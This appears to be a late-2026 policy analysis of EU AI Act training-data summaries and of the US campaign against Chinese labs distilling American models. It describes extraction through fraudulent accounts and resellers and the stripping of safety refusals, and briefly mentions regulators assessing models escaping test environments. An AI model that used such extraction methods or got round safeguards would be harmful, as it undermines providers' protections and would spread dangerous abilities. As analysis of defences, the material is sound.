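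### Copyright and training outside Europe

Developers must provide the training data summary wherever they trained the model. It is less certain how far the copyright policy requirement reaches, because Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not normally govern copying in Shenzhen. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, lawmakers extended the duty to copying done anywhere so that nobody would gain an advantage in the EU market by applying lower standards.

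In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the Amsterdam scholar João Pedro Quintais argues that Recital 106 creates a new duty, because Article 53 contains nothing about copying abroad. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital can explain a law's binding articles but cannot create duties of its own. Quintais also finds it odd to punish a provider for not complying with EU copyright law when it obeyed the copyright law that applied to its training.

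Other scholars disagree. Abbamonte treats the duty as a condition of market entry, which follows from the Act's general rule that it covers foreign providers. Eleonora Rosati argues that copying done to train a model is part of the same process as offering it in Europe, so EU law can reach both. As a compromise, Alexander Peukert would apply the duty if the developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais replies that ordinary copyright law already covers scraping with a clear link to EU territory. A Chinese crawler that copies pages from a server in Frankfurt might then have to respect opt-outs even if the recital has no force.

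*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a longer paper that received support from Meta and Google, stresses that the AI Act is public law based on product safety, whereas copyright gives private owners rights to enforce. Quintais's opponents can also use this distinction, because it supports treating the duty as a condition of market access.

No court has settled the dispute. Quintais prefers the Code of Practice, under which providers agree to respect European copyright rules throughout a model's development. A provider that signs it will find it harder to argue that opt-outs do not apply to its foreign data centre.

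### The Commission's new powers

Since August 2 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them. It can also tell a provider to correct a breach or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Tencent's revenue in 2024 was about 660 billion yuan (€85 billion), so its maximum fine would be roughly €2.5 billion.

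The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, who also had to assess dangers such as models escaping their test environments.

On August 24, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that officials had been very cooperative before August but now expected providers to have their documents ready. His firm, Prighter, represents the Chinese developer MiniMax in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models. These could make violations much easier to detect, since tests on a finished model reveal little about most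 of its sources. The office does not appear to have publicly named the companies it wrote to, or to have fined a provider or restricted a model over training data by early December.

### Eighty summaries and their grades

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been looking for the summaries and grading them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 as of August 7, only one of them from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including eight from Chinese providers: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax and one each from DeepSeek and Tencent.

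The lab scores each summary on 242 questions, weighted from 1 to 25 by importance. Naming the provider, for example, counts five times as much as writing the date correctly. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand it. A score of 95 per cent earns an A+, 60 a C+, 50 a C and 40 a D+. The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December, including these:

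| Provider | Country | Graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | France | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI (Apertus) | Switzerland | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Mistral | France | 5 | C | C |
| Google | United States | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | United States | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | United States | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | United States | 3 | C | D+ |
| MiniMax | China | 1 | C+ | C |
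| Tencent | China | 1 | C+ | C |
| ByteDance | China | 4 | C | D to D+ |
| DeepSeek | China | 1 | D+ | D+ |

MiniMax and Tencent did as well as Google and slightly better than OpenAI. DeepSeek did badly, and only Midjourney and an older Microsoft model received a lower transparency grade. The best grades went mostly to small developers that train on open data and have little reason to withhold information about it. Mistral is French, but its grades are much closer to Tencent's than to Pleias's.

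The grades are weak evidence of honesty. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains that the graders assume a statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. A developer could therefore leave out a pirated library, fill in every box and get an A. The weights are also a matter of judgement, so a one-grade difference between two companies should not count for much.

The lab lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one, all from Western companies. Google has 14, Anthropic six, and OpenAI, IBM and the German company Black Forest Labs four each. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and other summaries may already cover some of these models. The list also omits Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, three leading Chinese developers that do not appear among the 80 summaries either, so it does not show that Chinese companies comply and Western ones do not.

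### Whether enforcement caused the change

Developers had a legal duty to publish summaries of their training data for a year before fines became possible in August 2026, and the leading companies ignored it for most of that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published nothing meaningful, although all three had signed the Code of Practice. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries across all providers by January 12. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Pandit and Gahntz) reported that the biggest developers had still not published theirs. By the week in which fines became possible, 39 summaries had appeared. Since the duty itself had not changed, the prospect of enforcement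 very probably prompted the industry as a whole to publish.

For the Chinese companies, the evidence depends on when they published their summaries, and the lab's lists do not give those dates. MiniMax's case is the clearest. Its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives June 1 as the day the model entered the EU market and July 22 as the date of the summary. The company published seven weeks late and 11 days before it could be fined, which looks like a response to the deadline. But it had another motive too, since its *Terms & Policy* says it publishes the summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU.

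Tencent launched Hy3 Preview on April 23 and DeepSeek released V4 a day later, yet the lab found no summary from either company on August 7. Both may have published one after that date, perhaps because of the AI Office's letters. The lab may also have missed summaries that were already online. It called the summaries "VERY difficult to find" and found several by accident on obscure pages. OpenAI's was in a general help article about the AI Act.

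DeepSeek had technical documentation for V4 ready within days of the launch (DeepSeek, 2026). The document is a model card, not the training summary, but some of its headings, such as "model dependencies", also appear in the documentation form that accompanies the Code of Practice. DeepSeek may well have been preparing for the Act in April, three months before anyone could fine the company.

ByteDance could have published its summaries because it was releasing new products. Vercel's *Seedance 2.5* page lists the video model's release date as August 7, the day of the lab's first count. According to Black Belt News Network, the previous version, Seedance 2.0, launched in Africa, South America, the Middle East and South-East Asia in March, but not in Europe. If ByteDance launched it in Europe after August, it would have had no reason to publish a summary before then. The dates of its other two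 summaries, for Seed 2.0 Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro, are unclear.

Archived copies of the companies' websites from early August would show which summaries were already online. The date on a summary is helpful but can be wrong. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers models released in December 2025 but gives its last update as July 31, 2025, presumably a typo for 2026.

Enforcement is still the most likely main reason for Chinese developers' summaries, at least for MiniMax, but it does not explain which developers have published them. ByteDance owns TikTok and Tencent controls the Finnish games company Supercell, so both have valuable European businesses that a regulator could reach. Alibaba also has a lot to lose, with a cloud data centre in Frankfurt and large European customers, but it does not appear to have published a summary. DeepSeek has much less in Europe and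 has published one. Moonshot and Z.AI also seem to have few European assets and apparently have not published summaries.

Cost probably matters more than any of this. If a summary costs €100,000 to prepare and the fine is €15 million, publishing is cheaper than risking the fine once the chance of being fined exceeds 0.7 per cent. The hypothetical developer from earlier would have to spend €30 million to obey a rule about the data itself. If its turnover is below €500 million, even the certainty of a €15 million fine would not persuade it, and the Commission would have to threaten its sales. DeepSeek's summary, like the warning label it promised Italy's competition authority, is evidence that Chinese companies will obey a cheap rule, but only weak evidence that they would obey an expensive one.

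### Disclosure without restraint

A company can publish a summary of its training data without changing the data. MiniMax stopped collecting data for M3 by January 2026, released the model in June and wrote the summary in July. Writing the summary could therefore at most make MiniMax more careful about its next model.

MiniMax's summary also gives authors little to act on. MiniMax trained M3 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and over a million hours of video. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages, and it does not say which version it used. The template requires MiniMax to list the main websites it crawled, but the company gives only types of site, such as patent archives, government resources and "document-hosting and sharing services". If someone uploaded a novel to one of those services, the novelist could not tell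 from the summary whether MiniMax copied it.

MiniMax says it has signed the Code of Practice and that its crawler obeys robots.txt and cannot get past paywalls. For public datasets, it says it respects opt-outs "on all listed domains", but it lists no domains. The missing list matters because Common Crawl's copies may date from before an owner opted out. The Apertus team removed such copies, but MiniMax does not say whether it did.

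The template also covers distillation, and MiniMax states that its synthetic data came from its own models, including M2.7. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the AI Office could demand the training records, and a provider that supplies false information in response to a formal request risks a fine. The summary therefore has some value as a statement officials can later test.

American and European companies are hardly more forthcoming. In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled or mentioned any of the sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The size ranges also reveal little, because the top one starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard notes that a small open model with 3 billion parameters falls into the same range as a leading commercial system.

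Even so, the summaries improve on what some companies disclosed before. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored DeepSeek zero on explaining how it acquired its data. DeepSeek had said that V3's base model was trained on "plain web pages and e-books", which gives e-book authors very little information about whether their work was used.

### Open-weight models after a ban

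If the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, the provider can switch off its own website and stop offering downloads, but it cannot delete a copy that a manufacturer in Stuttgart keeps on its own servers. The Commission's power to restrict a general-purpose model applies to the model's provider, so it does not directly cover companies that have already downloaded the weights.

This permanence is part of the appeal for European companies. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, describes a shift towards Chinese open-weight models after the American government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. Lindy, a software company, cut the cost of running its models by about 95 per cent by switching from Claude to DeepSeek V4. When a company runs a model on its own hardware,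 the American government cannot cut off its access, and the European Union would largely be unable to do so either.

These companies' duties depend on how they use the model. A company that runs an unmodified model for its own staff does not have to provide a training summary, though it may have other duties under the AI Act if it uses the model for something sensitive, such as choosing whom to hire. A company that builds the model into a chatbot for customers must make sure those customers know they are dealing with a machine, but the original developer normally remains responsible for the summary.

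If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a European company that puts the model into a product sold there counts as the model's provider, under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. That company would have to summarise training data it has never seen. The guidelines are less clear about what happens when the Commission, rather than the developer, ends distribution. If officials applied the same reasoning, European companies could keep using a barred model internally but would struggle to sell products based on it.

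A company that retrains a model heavily also becomes a provider, but only for its changes. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, so a company could use about 930,000 chip-hours to modify it, at a cost of $1.9 million at $2 an hour, before it had to publish anything. Most companies spend far less on adapting models. REVERA explains that a company above the threshold has to summarize only the data it used for the modification. Microsoft has published such a summary for MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek remains responsible for disclosing the data it used to train R1, and because R1 came out in January 2025, that summary is not due until August 2027.

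In Germany, copyright owners may have a more direct way to stop companies from running a barred model. The Munich ruling against OpenAI suggests they could sue over any works the model has memorised.

A ban would also do little harm to some Chinese developers. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960 per cent in the nine months after R1, even though regulators had kept its share of Western markets low. It had 89 per cent of the market in China and 43 per cent in Russia. The article warns that keeping DeepSeek out may only make Europe more dependent on American AI. That would give the Commission a reason to hesitate before using its strongest power.

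The threat is greater for a developer that sells services as well as giving away weights. Models become outdated quickly, and a German manufacturer that has built Qwen into its software will want next year's version and a support contract. A ban would prevent Alibaba from selling it either, even if the manufacturer could keep using last year's model.

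## The American campaign against distillation by Chinese developers

The EU asks Chinese developers to describe their training data, while American AI companies want them to stop training on the answers that American models generate. Since April 2026, the US government has backed the companies with diplomatic protests and threats of sanctions. This campaign is the most direct attempt so far to enforce a training data rule against a rival state's developers, although the rule comes from private contracts.

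### Answers as training data

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions or tasks and training another model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

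Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tested how much this reasoning matters by training models on the output of its own Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent.

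A developer can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's outputs, and then use the grades in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

### A rule made by contract

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The company objects that Chinese laboratories broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

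Copyright adds little protection beyond those terms, because no human wrote the models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights the companies have in those answers, though Anthropic does so only if the customer obeys its terms.

The contract has weaknesses too. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, ruled that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts. He reasoned that X would otherwise be running a private copyright system. A distiller could make a similar argument, although chatbot answers are not public posts and another judge might disagree.

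Other laws cover some of the ways distillers get access. Anyone who pays with a stolen card commits a crime, whatever they do with the answers. But a developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller may have neither agreed to Anthropic's terms nor broken into anything. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, thinks American computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough to stop industrial-scale extraction. Trade secret law requires secrecy, which is hard to claim for answers sold to the public. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection, because companies try to keep it from their customers.

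### From February to September 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee on February 12 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed. Anthropic published its first detailed accusation on February 23, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It had matched some accounts to named DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

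On April 23 the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* discusses. The next day the State Department sent a cable to its posts worldwide. Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026) reports that diplomats were to raise the issue with foreign governments, and that Washington sent Beijing a separate protest. According to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, diplomats were also to warn about the risks of using distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up".

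Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reports that Anthropic wrote to senators in June, blaming operators linked to Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts. Soon after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, American officials accused the company of using Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to build it, and the Treasury threatened sanctions.

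Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher counts.

| Company | February report | September report | Period in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
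| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The table's figures cover different periods, so they cannot show how fast any one company's use grew. The counts also include exchanges that did not directly produce training data. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had, and Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in reporting high figures. But it has records that nobody outside the company can see, and it explains in some detail how it identified several of the laboratories.

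Chinese developers mostly reached Claude through resellers that ran many accounts under false identities. Some bought saved conversations from resellers. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

One of those Moonshot customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. If that is right, Moonshot sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company, which would give Beijing its own reason to stop at least this practice.

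### Testing the September advisory

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the American government's fullest public case so far against distillation by Chinese developers. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

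Some details of the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025.

| American model | Public release in 2025 | Next V3 or R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 24 | V3-0324, March 24 |
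| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April | R1-0528, May 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22 | R1-0528, May 28 |
| Grok 4 | July 9 | V3.1, August 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5 | V3.1, August 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | V3.1, August 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29 | V3.2, December 1 |

The agencies probably also meant the later versions, since DeepSeek kept the V3 name for a year. That would resolve most of the conflict. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late to count as mid-2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

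The advisory is weakest on the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the models it lists, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" (if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini) were available in time to be used for R1, and none of these was a reasoning model like R1. OpenAI's o1 was, but the advisory doesn't list it, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained some.

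The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it, so training on its answers is hard to describe as malicious. The list also includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI shut down in January 2024, more than a year before the campaign the agencies describe. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5.

The agencies also say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, but they do not say how much. Anthropic's September report offers only limited support for this claim. It says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more capable Mythos models. The only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Z.AI's. The agencies may well have intelligence from other sources, but they have not published it.

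There is better public evidence that some distillation took place. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for small Qwen models. The scale of later campaigns is also plausible, given how many accounts Anthropic says it traced.

It is harder to say whether distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the 36 trillion it used to train Qwen3. But a small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason and use tools. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with better engineering,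 algorithms and data.

### Beijing's replies

The Chinese government has denied the accusation and defended the practice. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to those models.

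The ministry also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. This argument is not very convincing because developers can add distilled data near the end of training, and MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new version of Claude.

The comparison with American companies is partly fair, but the permissions differ. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that trained on R1's answers broke no rule. Anthropic forbids training on its models' answers without permission.

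The ministry responded to the advisory on September 9. It called distillation a neutral technique used around the world and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing openly promotes the technique. In January eight government bodies included distillation in a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, although they did not tell companies to distil American models.

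Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. That leaves room for a deal over stolen cards and credentials, which few governments would defend, but a deal over distillation itself is much less likely.

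### The double standard

Beijing is not alone in accusing American developers of wanting one rule for themselves and another for everyone else. These developers have trained on books, articles and pictures without permission, which the Justice Department calls fair use. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in a settlement over pirated books. When it accused Chinese laboratories of taking its work, five months after the settlement became public, Lichtenberg (2026), of *Fortune*, described a continuing debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

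One defence is that the distillers lied to get access. Opening thousands of accounts with stolen payment details is different from reading a public web page. But American developers have not always respected limits on access. Anthropic built a library from pirated books. Reddit also sued the company in June 2025, alleging that it had kept scraping the site after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputes the allegation.

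Another defence is that distillers build a competing product. Authors make the same complaint about chatbots, and the Third Circuit accepted a version of it when Westlaw's owner sued Ross. If copyright covered chatbot answers, that ruling would be a useful precedent for Anthropic, but American developers would hardly want judges to apply it widely.

The safety argument against distillation does not depend on ownership. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with biological weapons, and says a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous abilities without the refusals. It reports that this happened in its own research even when the saved exchanges contained little about biology or hacking. This is a good reason to restrict distillation of the most capable models, but it would apply equally to an American distiller or to one that had paid.

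The charge is therefore largely fair on property. An American developer could answer it by supporting the principle that nobody may train on material obtained by bypassing its holder's access controls. A newspaper could then use the same principle against that developer.

### The bill and the missing sanctions

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would require the government to take specific actions. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, lists two Michigan Republicans, Bill Huizenga as lead sponsor and John Moolenaar as a cosponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have become law.

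Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of foreign "extraction attackers". PolicyRisk explains that the Commerce Department would then have 210 days to decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets.

Under the amended text Huizenga filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), training that follows a model owner's terms of service counts as a legitimate research method. A private company's contract would thus help decide whom the government punishes, which no newspaper's terms of service can do.

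The government could act without a new law. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, points to the existing Entity List and to a 2022 statute that allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets. Yet Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no additions to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, and there appear to have been none by early December. Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 because of its alleged work for the Chinese military, but it was still able to use Claude.

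Washington has several reasons to hesitate. China has promised to retaliate, the two governments are keeping a trade truce, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in November. American businesses also use Chinese models heavily. By early September, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Congress has paid more attention to what the government itself buys. A Senate proposal for the 2027 defence budget would stop the Pentagon from using many Chinese models, as well as models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. To comply with this provenance rule, contractors would need to know which other models had helped to train the one they were selling. The proposal had not become law by mid-October.

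### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic at first relied mainly on banning accounts, with limited success. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. In July, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) was already pessimistic about the whole effort.

Anthropic has since made each account less useful to a distiller. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing customers the full version. New accounts cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation in ways that might expose the full reasoning. Automated detectors block suspicious requests, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate detectors block. Customers may have to prove their identity.

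Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, estimates that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it does not mean that distillers get 90 per cent fewer answers. The figure also excludes any distillation that Anthropic failed to notice.

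Anthropic says its safeguards turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and some honest developers had to change their software. Its detectors wrongly flag fewer than one request in 1,000, but that could still mean almost 1,000 mistakes in every million honest requests. The three agencies recommended going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Customers wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

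Distillers can also turn to other models. Z.AI gave up on distilling Fable's hacking abilities because the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic has urged its competitors to adopt similar defences, but they would lose revenue by refusing customers, at least in the short run.

### Z.AI's late model

The best public evidence that the safeguards have slowed a Chinese developer is a Reuters report of November 26, which The Business Times carried. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new American chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

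This account comes from a single anonymous source describing a partial cause of the delay, and large models often run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Still, the timing is consistent with it, since Anthropic tightened its safeguards between late August and October, when Z.AI would have been preparing data for a November release. The chip rule took effect only on November 19, so it is unlikely to be the main reason Z.AI missed the original date.

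Z.AI continued to release models, launching GLM-5.4 on November 23. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times the size. If that is true, losing answers from American models has slowed Z.AI's largest project but has not made the company much less competitive so far. A clearer test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind American ones on programming and reasoning in 2027, though the chip rule will make it hard to tell whether the loss of those answers was the cause.

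### Access control and punishment

The penalties in the compliance condition, *d × L > C*, depend on *L*, the loss they could impose. Access control instead reduces what the distiller gains, so it can work even when *L* is zero.

Suppose distilled data is worth €30 million to a developer, and the accounts needed to collect it cost €2 million. Without safeguards, the developer gains €28 million. If it gets only a tenth of the data, worth €3 million, it still gains €1 million and will probably continue. If it gets a hundredth, worth €300,000, it loses €1.7 million and has a financial reason to stop. The difference between Anthropic's 90 and 99 per cent could determine whether distillation is worthwhile.

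However, the value of the data probably falls more slowly than the amount. The first few thousand good examples may teach a model more than the next million, and Anthropic found that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. Safeguards may therefore need to be better than this example suggests.

Developers can act much faster than the government. Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of an attack, whereas H.R. 8283 would give officials 210 days just to decide on a listing. Anthropic also did not need Beijing's consent, a court or a president willing to risk a trade dispute. But it can protect only data it has not yet given out. It cannot take back the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, for which punishment is the only remedy.

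### What websites and publishers could copy

Most publishers have relied on robots.txt, which cannot block a crawler. Developers that obey it are at a disadvantage because they lose data that others still collect. A technical barrier applies to both groups and works equally well on Chinese and American crawlers, whether or not Beijing has agreed to any rules.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and testing a way to charge them for each visit. It can spot a disguised crawler by its behaviour across thousands of sites, which a small newspaper could not do alone. Publishers can also put their archives behind a login and sell them to developers whose identity they have checked.

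But an article is harder to guard than a model. Anthropic can sell Claude's answer and hide the reasoning behind it, while a newspaper has to show its readers the whole article. A distiller is conspicuous because it needs thousands or millions of answers, whereas a crawler needs to visit each page only once, and a developer needs only one copy of a novel. Other sites then republish the text, which is why blocking crawlers gave the *New York Times* little protection in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

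Access control therefore suits some publishers much better than others. A legal or financial database that answers one search at a time for known subscribers is in nearly the same position as Anthropic. It can limit unusual use and hold back most of its collection. But a customer may still pass the material on, as Claude's resellers did. Ross got its Westlaw material through a contractor. A free news site that depends on search engines and advertising can't hide its articles without losing its readers, and restricting access to an open-access medical journal would defeat its purpose.

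A barrier may also strengthen a publisher's legal position in Europe if the Court of Justice agrees with Advocate General Szpunar about developers that bypass barriers. But against a Chinese developer with no European assets, the barrier protects the publisher more than a lawsuit would.

Publishers would gain most by protecting new and specialised material, because developers already have copies of much of the older web. But the more of this material publishers restrict, the less is available to libraries, researchers and readers who cannot pay, and to developers such as the Apertus team that already respect publishers' wishes.
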